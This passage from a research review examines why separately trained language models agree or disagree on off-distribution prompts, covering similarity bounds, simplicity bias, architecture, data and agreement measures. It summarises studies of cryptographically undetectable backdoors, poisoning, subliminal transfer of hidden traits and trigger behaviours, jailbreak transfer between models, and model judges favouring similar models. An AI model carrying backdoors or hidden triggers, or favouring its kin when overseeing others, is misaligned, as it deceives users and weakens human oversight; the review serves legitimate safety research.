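This example works because both models become almost certain of one token. In ordinary text, several tokens are often plausible, and a model with low excess loss has to get their relative probabilities right, which restricts how it can arrange their vectors. The construction therefore doesn't apply directly to two good models of ordinary text. But as Nielsen and colleagues point out, usually only a few next tokens are plausible, and the loss barely constrains how a model ranks the thousands of others. This matters for jailbreaks because a successful one makes a model produce tokens that it would normally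 give very little probability.

They found something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They restricted the last layer to two numbers per image. Two runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one and between automobiles and horses in the other. The similarity score was 0.55. The runs had nearly equal loss and different representations, but their outputs also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats, so they don't show that nearly identical outputs can come from different representations. Fitting ten categories into a plane also forces arbitrary choices about which ones are neighbours, while a representation with thousands of dimensions leaves much more room.

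### Distances that do limit the difference

KL divergence gives little weight to improbable tokens, so it can stay close to zero despite the rearrangement. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter measure, the log-likelihood variance distance. They take the logarithm of each token's probability relative to a reference token, rescale it, and measure how much the difference between the two models varies from prompt to prompt. They do the same across tokens for individual prompts, then take the largest value. A token with a probability of one in a million can therefore matter as much as a likely one. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

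If the distance between two models is at most ε, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the last layer and a difference of 0 means the representations are equivalent. The bound is uninformative once it reaches 1, so for a model with 1,000 dimensions, ε would have to be below 0.0005. The CIFAR-10 classifiers had only two dimensions in that layer, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.25, but they were 1.55 apart.

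Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points in a plane, with 20 runs for each width. On average, the wider networks were closer to one another under this distance and had more similar representations, and the results varied less between runs. This supports the idea that larger models converge, although the task was tiny and even the largest network was far smaller than a language model.

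A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, gives a simpler measure, based on the average squared difference between the two models' logits. A small logit distance guarantees similar representations. The follow-up also asks when a small KL divergence would guarantee a small logit distance, and finds that it does if both models give every token a probability of at least τ:

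(logit distance)² ≤ 4(log τ)²/τ × KL divergence

In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the least probable token has a probability of at most 1/32,000, so the multiplier is at least 14 million. This makes the guarantee useless at any KL divergence that a real pair of models could reach.

The follow-up tested this by distillation, training a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". On a synthetic task, students trained to minimise KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but their similarity score with the teacher was 0.58. Students trained to minimise logit distance had the same accuracy and a score of 0.999. On images of birds, a simple classifier could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's representations, but it did barely better than guessing among the 33 options when it used the KL-trained students' representations.

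These students show that models with equal accuracy can have different representations. They are weaker evidence that the same is true of models whose outputs are equally close to the teacher's. On both of these datasets, the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the students trained on KL divergence had not fully minimized it.

Two models with identical outputs on every prompt could still behave differently after further training. Networks can compute the same function with different internal parameters, and the same training can then change them in different ways. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues copied a small transformer into a larger one without changing what it computed. This showed that the larger network could behave exactly like the small one, but ordinary training led it to a different solution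 with the same pretraining loss. After fine-tuning, the accuracy of the two solutions differed by 10%. Developers make chat models by further training of this kind, so two pretrained models that agree may produce chat models that don't.

### Planted backdoors

The most extreme examples of hidden disagreement are deliberate backdoors, which are concealed mechanisms that let whoever planted them change a model's output on demand. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on as many past applications as it likes, but the company can still keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

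Goldwasser and colleagues describe a general way to plant a backdoor in any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. The altered classifier behaves like the original unless its input contains a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The altered classifier is therefore practically as accurate as the original on ordinary data. As Goldwasser and colleagues note, a backdoor can be undetectable only if the inputs that trigger it make up a vanishingly small share of that data. Yet the key's holder can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

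They also show how to hide a backdoor in two simple kinds of network from someone who can inspect the whole trained model and its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attackers cannot get this secrecy by poisoning training labels alone if the defender has as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used.

Two models can therefore agree on every prompt that a tester could feasibly try and still disagree on others. This disagreement is harder to find than the one in the toy language, where a few strange prompts are enough to expose it. But someone has to insert the backdoor, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a signature check by accident.

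### What ordinary training produces

The other existence proofs also don't show that ordinary training produces such models. A model that never follows the counting rule has practically the same loss as one that often does, but producing it took poisoned training examples. The lowest score on the rule among the 20 ordinary runs was 33.9%. Models that can't learn in context can come arbitrarily close to the data distribution, yet Reizinger and colleagues note that even fairly small transformers, with losses only near the minimum, do learn in context.

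Reizinger and colleagues suggest treating inductive bias as something like a prior probability over models. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Training may reach one low-loss model almost every time and another practically never, even though their losses are equal. An existence proof doesn't establish those odds. The runs with different random numbers give some information about them, and show that ordinary training can produce moderate disagreement between models, at least for tiny models of a two-letter language.

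## What determines behaviour on prompts the loss does not cover

A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. A training step that improves its predictions on a cooking blog therefore also slightly changes its responses to other prompts, including strings that appear in no training text. Its response to a nonsense prompt is a side effect of training on other text. Two models could respond to that prompt in the same way if something in their training leads them to the same solution.

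### Simplicity bias

The main theoretical reason to expect different networks to behave alike on prompts the training text doesn't cover is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to favour simple solutions even when more complicated ones fit the data equally well. If many rules fit the training text and every network learns the simplest, they will all apply the same rule to those prompts.

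There is some evidence that networks are biased towards simple functions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes work by Mingard and colleagues on how likely an untrained network is to compute each possible function. The probability fell roughly as 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of the function's description in bits, estimated with a compression algorithm. A function that takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times less likely. Transformers also typically learn patterns that involve few inputs before those that involve many, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025).

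*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* turns the idea into a recipe for ideal prediction on out-of-support prompts. Every possible explanation of the training text starts with a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is now the length of the shortest program that computes it. Explanations gain weight if they give the training text a high probability, and the ideal prediction is the weighted average of what they predict. Suppose two explanations fit the training text equally well but disagree about a prompt outside it. Then

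odds of explanation 1 against explanation 2 = 2^(K₂ − K₁)

The training text no longer affects the comparison, so the preference for simplicity decides between them, however much text there is. No computer could carry out this procedure exactly, but a transformer trained on the toy language of a's and b's behaved roughly this way. It first learned the simpler rule, to put a's before b's, and only later learned to match the number of a's to the number of b's.

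The argument's weak point is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant c, whatever the object, and on ordinary text enough data will outweigh that constant. This usual defence fails on an out-of-support prompt, where there are no data to outweigh it. K₁ and K₂ can each change by c, so the odds can change by a factor of up to 2^(2c), which is about a million if c is only 10 bits. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) raises a similar objection to using K to study human concepts, where appealing to the constant only moves the arbitrary choice to how the mind encodes objects.

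A neural network's architecture helps determine which solutions are simple for it, much as the choice of programming language determines which programs are short. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that a network's bias towards simple solutions depends on design choices, particularly the activation function, which is the formula each unit applies to its input. *Solomonoff induction* states that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so every predictor favours simplicity by some standard. Two models that both favour simple solutions will therefore agree only if the same solutions are simple for both.

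### Architecture

An LSTM, an older kind of network, reads text one token at a time and updates a memory. To track whether the number of a's so far is even, it only has to flip one stored value at each a. A transformer has no such running memory and compares the tokens with one another. Earlier work found that transformers do poorly at this kind of counting.

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* compared four kinds of network on the a's and b's: an LSTM, an extended version called xLSTM, a transformer, and Mamba, a newer design that, like the LSTM, carries a running state. It also tested them on five other two-rule languages, again with prompts that broke one of the rules. The table shows how often each network kept the other rule, averaged over the best scores of five runs.

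| Language | Test losses | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | 0.274–0.284 | 50% | 86% | 68% | 59% | 45% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | 0.037–0.039 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | 0.266–0.277 | 13% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 98% |
| Paired brackets and parentheses, nesting optional | 0.640–0.675 | 13% | 100% | 77% | 68% | 98% |
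| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 0.017–0.024 | 0.3% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 19% |

The nested brackets give the cleanest comparison. On valid prompts, the LSTM handled square brackets correctly 96% of the time and the transformer 97%. When the prompt began with a closing parenthesis, which no valid string does, the LSTM's accuracy fell to 54%, while the transformer's was 98%.

The even-number results need a different interpretation because, in the second language, the transformer followed the counting rule only 16% of the time even on valid prompts. It had not learned the rule, although its loss was only 0.002 higher than the LSTM's.

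Differences in architecture can therefore make models behave differently on out-of-support prompts even when their losses nearly match. In practice, architecture probably does more to make large language models behave alike, since most of them are transformers.

### Random numbers in training

Models with the same architecture can still behave differently on these prompts, because training starts from random parameters and usually takes the data in random order. In the first language in the table, the transformer's scores averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points across runs. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a spread that wide means some runs kept the rule nearly always and others hardly ever.

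Researchers trained 100 small networks on data that fit two different rules, varying only the random starting parameters. The rules were the multiplication tables of two finite groups, each with 120 elements. A group's table gives the product of any two of its elements, and these two tables agree on 55% of their entries. The training data consisted of exactly those shared entries. About 4% of the networks completed one table and 6% completed the other. The remaining 90% or so memorised the shared entries but completed neither table, and their answers to the missing entries varied widely.

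In a test with two smaller groups, 6.5% of 10,000 networks completed one group's table, 0.5% completed the other's, and 93% completed neither. The networks that completed the more common table tended to have smaller parameters and to score as simpler on a separate measure of complexity. This fits simplicity bias, but the experimenters could not find a measure of a group's complexity that always predicted which table more networks would complete.

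*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) trained small networks to turn English statements into questions and tested them on a kind of sentence missing from training. For one architecture, the share of questions that began with the right word ranged from 17% to 90% depending on the random seed. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), training loss and accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence were steady in every run. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds settled in some runs but kept fluctuating in others, so two snapshots from the same run could give different answers.

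These networks were all tiny, and they were deliberately trained on data that fit more than one rule. A large web corpus contains much more evidence about most rules, so chance should have less effect on which rule a model learns.

### Training data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved snapshots of models during training. They asked how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on other tasks, such as exam questions, where they scored only the correct answer. The relation followed a curve of the form

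task loss = A × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

Here E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus can reach on the text and on the task, and A and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training corpus moved the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or tokeniser moved it a little, and changing model size or optimiser settings had almost no effect.

Mamba and Llama, a transformer, with about 420 million parameters each, had average task losses of 3.88 and 4.04 when trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. When trained on C4, a more general web corpus, their losses were 4.75 and 4.78. Changing the corpus therefore changed the loss by 0.7 to 0.9, while changing the architecture changed it by at most 0.16. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had almost the same average loss on general text, 3.63 and 3.61, but their losses on MMLU, a set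 of multiple-choice exam questions, were 2.14 and 5.04.

Training on the same corpus thus makes models' average performance more similar on tasks they weren't trained for. This is consistent with the results on formal languages, because English exam questions resemble web text much more than a string with a misplaced parenthesis resembles the valid strings of a language that forbids it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that common architectures may have very similar inductive biases, but leave open whether the models behave alike in more detail.

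### Separate training runs on the same data

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied behaviour on individual prompts, starting with 75 transformers with a billion parameters each, from three training runs on each of 25 corpora. Each model went through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 chat models. Every chat model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. These prompts are mostly readable text, so they lie in the tail of the training distribution rather than outside its support.

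Chang and colleagues measured the share of each model's replies to each prompt that were not refusals. They then correlated these shares across prompts for every pair of models, correcting for the noise from estimating each share from only 20 replies.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same corpus, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the corpus | 0.779 |

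Retraining on the same corpus changed which jailbreaks worked, and switching to a different corpus added far less change. The corpora may have overlapped a good deal in content, though, which would make the effect of data look smaller than it is.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another run on the same corpus 93% as often. This is partly because some jailbreak templates work well on all the models and some requests are easy for all of them to refuse. On the prompts where Chang and colleagues could subtract both effects, the gap in correlation between same-run and separate-run pairs rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The models were much more alike in how well a template worked on them overall than in how well it worked with a particular request.

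The corpus mattered more for how often a model broke. It accounted for 49% of the variation in the overall rate, although the uncertainty range was wide (12% to 70%). This fits Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that data largely determine average performance.

Small disturbances during training seem to be enough to send a model to a different solution, and matching the starting parameters and data order does little to prevent it. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with both matched, so that only hardware, software and tiny numerical differences in the calculations could vary. The repeats correlated at just 0.844 with the original and with each other, compared with 0.814 for ordinary separate runs on the same corpus. Matching only the starting parameters, or only the data order, made no detectable difference.

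These models are small by current standards and come from one family. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, but when two of the researchers labelled replies from four models by hand, pairs from the same run again agreed more.

### Subliminal learning

Training data can also change behaviour that has no visible connection to its content. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, writes sequences of numbers. Researchers filter out everything except the numbers and train a "student" model on them. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found this effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model but not, for example, when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

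A student can pick up a conditional behaviour from its teacher as well as a simple preference. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on numbers the teacher generated answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The numbers contained neither names nor French, so training never directly tested the student on this behaviour.

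Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Under suitable conditions, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any text then also moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction, which can change the student's behaviour on every topic. If the student starts from different parameters, training on the same outputs need not have these side effects.

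*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences, which came from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from 0 of 1,000 answers before training. The same data therefore made both models more likely to name the cat, but the effect was much larger in the Qwen student.

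In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the effects of the things that a teacher and student share when they are the same model. Using small Pythia models, they measured how much more probability a student gave to the teacher's favourite animal than a matched control did. Among students that beat every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, 6.0 when they shared only their starting parameters, 1.9 when they shared only the order of the data, and 0.8 when they shared neither. Sharing the starting parameters therefore helped in these models but was not necessary. In the OLMo family it did not help. The median gain was 2.1 points with shared starting parameters and a different corpus, and 2.5 with neither in common.

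The advantage of a shared base model also depends on how the student is trained. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage from sharing a base model when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its sampled numbers.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the instructions at the start of the chat matched those used in training. Without any instructions, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. In their tests the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead of a small added set, although Tang and colleagues found it when training all of a Pythia model's parameters.

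### Tokenisers

Two models can receive different inputs from the same prompt if their tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, divide it differently. A common English word is often a single token in both models, but a string of random characters may be split into quite different fragments, some of which hardly ever appeared in training. Differences between tokenisers should therefore make the models' outputs differ most on garbled text. A shared tokeniser removes this source of difference.

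Mayilvahanan and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks, so the small effect they measured is little evidence about such text. A better test bed is *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a set of fourteen models with the same architecture, data, training budget and starting parameters but different tokenisers. One of the fourteen reads raw bytes, according to *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026). The accompanying benchmark measures how well each model handles realistic changes to text in five languages. Researchers could also test whether the fourteen models make the same mistakes.

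### Post-training

If developers train their chat models on similar safety examples, the models should respond more similarly to prompts that resemble those examples. But safety training uses much less text than pretraining, so the behaviour it produces depends more on the model it starts from.

The models in Chang and colleagues' study were all trained on the same safety examples, but which jailbreaks worked still depended strongly on the pretraining run. For three of the pretrained models, the researchers replaced the safety examples with others from public collections. The gap in correlation between same-run and separate-run pairs barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.178. They also cite work by Lu and colleagues in which versions of a model that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text refused differently after identical post-training.

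Changing only the order of the safety examples had a small effect on the overall pattern, but it sometimes changed which attack was most successful. The most successful of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most successful on its reshuffled counterpart in 67% of pairs. For models from separate pretraining runs on the same corpus, the figure was 27%.

Further training can also remove behaviour that its loss does not cover. In the group experiment, some networks first learned one group's whole multiplication table, then continued training on only the entries it shared with the other group's table. About 7% of them lost part of the original table but still got every shared entry right.

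## Measuring agreement between models on prompts outside the training data

The toy-language experiments recorded how often each model kept a rule, but only a comparison prompt by prompt can tell whether two models agree.

A good comparison first establishes that the prompts are off-distribution. It also needs a way to compare replies from models with different vocabularies, a correction for chance agreement, and reference points for high and low agreement. Researchers have worked out most of these steps on ordinary questions, but hardly anyone has applied them to off-distribution prompts.

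### Checking that a prompt is off-distribution

Researchers can be certain that a prompt is out of support only when the training data comes from a synthetic grammar, such as the language of a's and b's, because they can then list every out-of-support prompt of a given length. But models trained on such a language are tiny and have no English in their training data, so their behaviour may be weak evidence about large models.

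For real text, the closest way to check whether a prompt is outside the training distribution is to search the training corpus for the exact prompt. This works only if the developer has published the corpus, as with the Pythia models, which were trained on a public text collection called the Pile. A match shows that the prompt is in the support of the training distribution, but finding no match shows very little, because most ordinary 20-token strings are missing from the corpus too. An exact search also misses near copies that differ by a comma, and it doesn't cover the conversations used to turn a pretrained model into a chat model.

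Searching for short fragments is more informative. Most runs of three or four words in an ordinary sentence occur somewhere in a large corpus, while most runs of the same length in a random string don't. Missing fragments are good evidence that a string is very rare, though they can't show that its probability is zero.

The third test is perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token on the prompt. A loss of 2 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 7, so the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among seven equally likely tokens at each step. For long strings of tokens drawn at random from a 32,000-token vocabulary, no model can typically get a perplexity much below 32,000.

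Perplexity is easy to compute, but it depends on a model's probabilities, which may be inaccurate for rare strings even when the model's average loss is low. It also measures how unpredictable a text is, which can differ from how rare that kind of text is. A list of serial numbers has high perplexity, although such lists are common on the web. Few people write pages that repeat one word 500 times, but such a page has low perplexity because the model can soon predict the repetition. A random string is a fairly safe choice for a prompt outside the training data if its fragments are absent from the corpus and its perplexity is high under several models.

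When questions have known answers, researchers also need to check whether a model has already seen those answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. He treated a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the right outcome a probability above 95%, which was true of 27.1% of the questions. This test is crude because it would also flag easy questions. It also removes questions because the models agreed on them, even though the study set out to measure agreement.

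### Comparing replies from models with different tokenisers

If two models share a tokeniser, one can measure their agreement on a prompt by calculating the KL divergence or total variation distance between their next-token distributions. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that KL divergence can't be calculated directly when the tokenisers differ, because the two distributions cover different sets of tokens. They suggest converting both to distributions over bytes or words.

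Another solution is to compare the probabilities of whole strings. Any language model gives a probability to a piece of text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To compare two models on a prompt x, one can sample many replies y from the first model and calculate

KL per byte ≈ average of [log q₁(y|x) − log q₂(y|x)] / average length of y in bytes

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to the reply. Both models score the same text, so they can use different tokenisers. However, a tokeniser can often split a string in several ways, and scoring only the usual split slightly understates the string's probability. The method requires access to both models' probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold.

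Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated string-level divergence without sampling any replies. They had each model score the same 10,000 passages from the Pile, averaging 972 bytes. For each pair of models, they calculated the difference in log probability on each passage and took half the variance of these differences as the estimate. Training runs of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with different random seeds were about 0.1 bits per byte apart. The median divergence was 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version, 0.95 between models of the same type, and 2.2 between randomly chosen models of any type.

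The ordering of these results is more trustworthy than their size. An estimate of 2.2 bits per byte means that the difference in log probability has a standard deviation of about 54 nats per passage, or only 0.08 bits per byte. Two models could differ this much if one were slightly but consistently better at code and the other at fiction. Kishino and colleagues also did not examine how the results change on other kinds of text, so we can't assume that the same scale applies to nonsense text.

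Researchers often have only the models' replies. The simplest check is whether both replies begin with the same token, or the same word if the tokenisers differ. This check can miss agreement, because "Sure" and "Certainly" count as different. It can also find false agreement, because two replies that begin with "I" count as the same even if one refuses and the other complies.

A person or another language model can judge whether two replies mean the same thing, or whether both comply with the request. Model judges have biases, however. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5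 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

Software can also compare replies without a judge. An embedding model turns each reply into a vector, and replies with similar meanings get similar vectors. A compression program can test whether one reply makes the other easier to compress, which happens when the two share wording or structure. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried both methods on replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. After correcting for how often each byte occurred, they found that models whose replies were further apart under compression made somewhat fewer of the same errors on separate tests. Distance in meaning showed no clear relation to shared errors when they controlled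 only for the models' accuracy.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties. Researchers can take the questions that both models got wrong and count how often the two chose the same wrong option. This same-wrong-answer rate excludes agreement that arises because both models know the answer. A nonsense prompt has no right answer, so the equivalent measure is how often both models choose the same option.

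### Correcting for chance

Suppose two chat models receive the same 100 strange prompts, each containing a request they should refuse. Model A complies with 30 and model B with 40. If their decisions were independent, both would comply with 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the prompts and both would refuse 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so they would agree on 54% by chance.

If they in fact agree on 70%, the usual correction is Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the models achieve:

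κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. The figures in the example fix all four outcomes:

| | B complies | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 20 | 10 |
| A refuses | 20 | 50 |

Kappa can't reach 1 here, because B complies more often than A. Even if B complied with every prompt that worked on A, the two models would agree on only 90% of prompts, for a kappa of 0.78. With only 100 prompts, the standard error is also large, at about 0.10, so the data are compatible with a kappa from about 0.15 to 0.54.

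Raw agreement is most misleading when both models nearly always refuse. If each model complies with 2 prompts in 100, and both comply with one of the same prompts, they agree on 98% of prompts. Chance alone would give 96% agreement, so kappa is 0.49.

When there are more than two possible replies, the chance level of agreement should be calculated from how often each model actually gives each reply, because models favour some replies over others. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked instruction-tuned models for a random number from 1 to 10, and 7 was the most common answer in 28 of 33 combinations of model and test condition. If two models each answer 7 half the time and otherwise choose evenly among the other nine numbers, they will give the same number about 28% of the time, even if neither model's choice depends on the other's. The figure would be 10% if they chose evenly among all ten numbers.

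The choice of agreement measure can matter as much as the chance correction. Fehlauer and colleagues give the example of two untrained models whose next-token distributions are both nearly uniform. The KL divergence between them is tiny, but their scores for successive tokens hardly correlate because the small differences are random. If two models instead predict words using only how common each word is, and differ in how strongly they favour common words, their scores correlate almost perfectly although their probabilities differ.

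### Transfer rates and the target's base rate

A transfer rate also needs a baseline, which is the second model's compliance rate on all the prompts. In the example, 20 of the 30 prompts that worked on A also worked on B, so the transfer rate from A to B is 67%. B complied with 40% of all the prompts, so knowing that a prompt worked on A raises the chance that it works on B from 40% to 67%. If only 12 of the 30 had transferred, the rate would have been 40%, the same as the baseline, and would have shown no relation between the models.

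Two baselines help when measuring how well adversarial suffixes transfer. The first is how often the target model answers the same requests with no suffix, which shows whether the suffix makes any difference. The second is how often it answers them with a random string of the same length attached, which shows whether the effect depends on the particular suffix. Without these baselines, a high transfer rate may only mean that the target rarely refuses.

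### Setting a ceiling and a floor

A kappa of 0.35 is hard to interpret by itself. A natural ceiling is the agreement between two training runs of the same model that differ only in random seed. If those two models disagree on half of all nonsense prompts, we should not expect models from different companies to agree much more often.

Sampling also limits measured agreement, because two replies from the same model to the same prompt can differ. If a model gives each of two replies a probability of 50%, two samples from it will match only half the time. Comparing each model's replies with a second sample from the same model shows how much disagreement sampling alone produces.

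To find the baseline level of agreement, one can compare a model's reply to one prompt with another model's reply to a different prompt. Because the prompts differ, any agreement comes from general habits, such as opening phrases that both models often use.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) uses both reference points, although it compares attention inside the models and not their outputs. (Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens.) Across 67 models and 850 natural documents, the average agreement was:

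| Pair of models | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same family, different size | 0.889 |
| Same model, different random seed | 0.821 |
| Same architecture, different developer | 0.788 |
| Different developer and data | 0.755 |
| Any two models, each reading a different document | 0.014 |

Agreement between models from different developers, trained on different data, was 92% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. The ceiling isn't a strict maximum, since models of different sizes from one family agreed more than models that differed only in their seed, possibly because the seed comparison used small Pythia models. The 92% figure is for ordinary text, and agreement was lower on text that models had generated.

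Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their jailbreak study for outputs in the tail of the distribution. The correlation between models trained on different corpora was 0.779, and separate runs on one corpus reached only 0.811. The first figure is therefore close to the most one could expect, at least for models of the same architecture with the same safety training.

Models look less similar when measured by string-level divergence. On Kishino and colleagues' scale, models of different types were about 20 times as far apart as two runs of the same small model. Whether models are "almost as similar as two training runs" can therefore depend on the measure.

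### Correlated errors on ordinary questions

The largest studies of agreement between models use test questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers from HuggingFace's leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 questions). When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the HuggingFace data and 60% of the time on HELM.

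HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Most of HuggingFace's questions have nine wrong options, so the random rate is lower, at 12.7%. With these baselines, the kappa formula gives 0.34 for HuggingFace and 0.40 for HELM, which removes most of the gap between the two results.

When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate, even if they came from different developers. On HELM, a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with a rise of about 5 percentage points in this rate, while having the same developer added only 2 points. The questions may explain some of this, because a question that two very accurate models both miss probably has an unusually plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

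Tieman and Markou's chance correction, published in September 2026, takes tempting options into account. Their 38 models, some of them from 2026, answered questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair, Tieman and Markou took all the cases in which at least one model was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. Their chance level for this rate is

expected = p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h

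Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. If their errors are independent, the fraction is the probability that both are wrong, given that at least one is. The last factor, h, is the probability that two wrong answers drawn from the other 36 models are the same, averaged over questions. If both models are wrong 40% of the time and h is 0.5, the expected rate is 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%. An observed rate of 25% would give a kappa of 0.14.

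They found values of that order. Averaged over the ten benchmarks, kappa was 0.17 for the pairs of models whose replies were most similar under their compression measure and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. These values can't be compared directly with the 0.34 and 0.40 from Kim and colleagues' data, because the rate has a different denominator as well as a stricter baseline. The correction also leaves in some agreement unrelated to the choice of wrong answer. Two models that simply find the same questions hard will have a positive kappa, because their errors coincide more often than the fraction assumes.

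The choice of baseline also depends on the question. Tieman and Markou asked whether particular pairs of models fail together more than models usually do. If the question is whether models in general respond alike to nonsense, their baseline would subtract the similarity being measured. If all 38 models gave the same odd reply to a random string, h would be 1 for that string, and the formula would count the match as expected. The floor based on mismatched prompts would not subtract this similarity.

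Goel and colleagues' own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the probabilities that models give to each option instead of only their final answers. For each question, the observed agreement is the probability that both models would pick the same option if each drew one at random from its own distribution:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

If every question has k options, the chance level is

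chance = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. CAPA then uses the same formula as kappa. An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right, so it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA counts them as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, in line with Kim and colleagues' result.

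CAPA would need changes to work on nonsense prompts, because it uses the right answer to calculate the chance level and these prompts have none. It also penalises uncertainty. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. The models are almost identical, with a total variation distance of 0.02, but their observed agreement is 0.50. If the first model instead gives 99% and 1%, the observed agreement rises to 0.51, although the distance is now 0.48. Two models that are unsure how to respond to a random string could therefore have a low CAPA even if they make the same predictions.

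Two other studies report high correlations without a chance correction. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, examined 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their scores on individual questions correlated at 0.67 within a family of models and at 0.53 between families. Some images are harder than others for every model, which would produce a positive correlation even between models with little else in common. The higher correlation within families is better evidence that related models share errors, but the largest family included several fine-tuned versions of one model.

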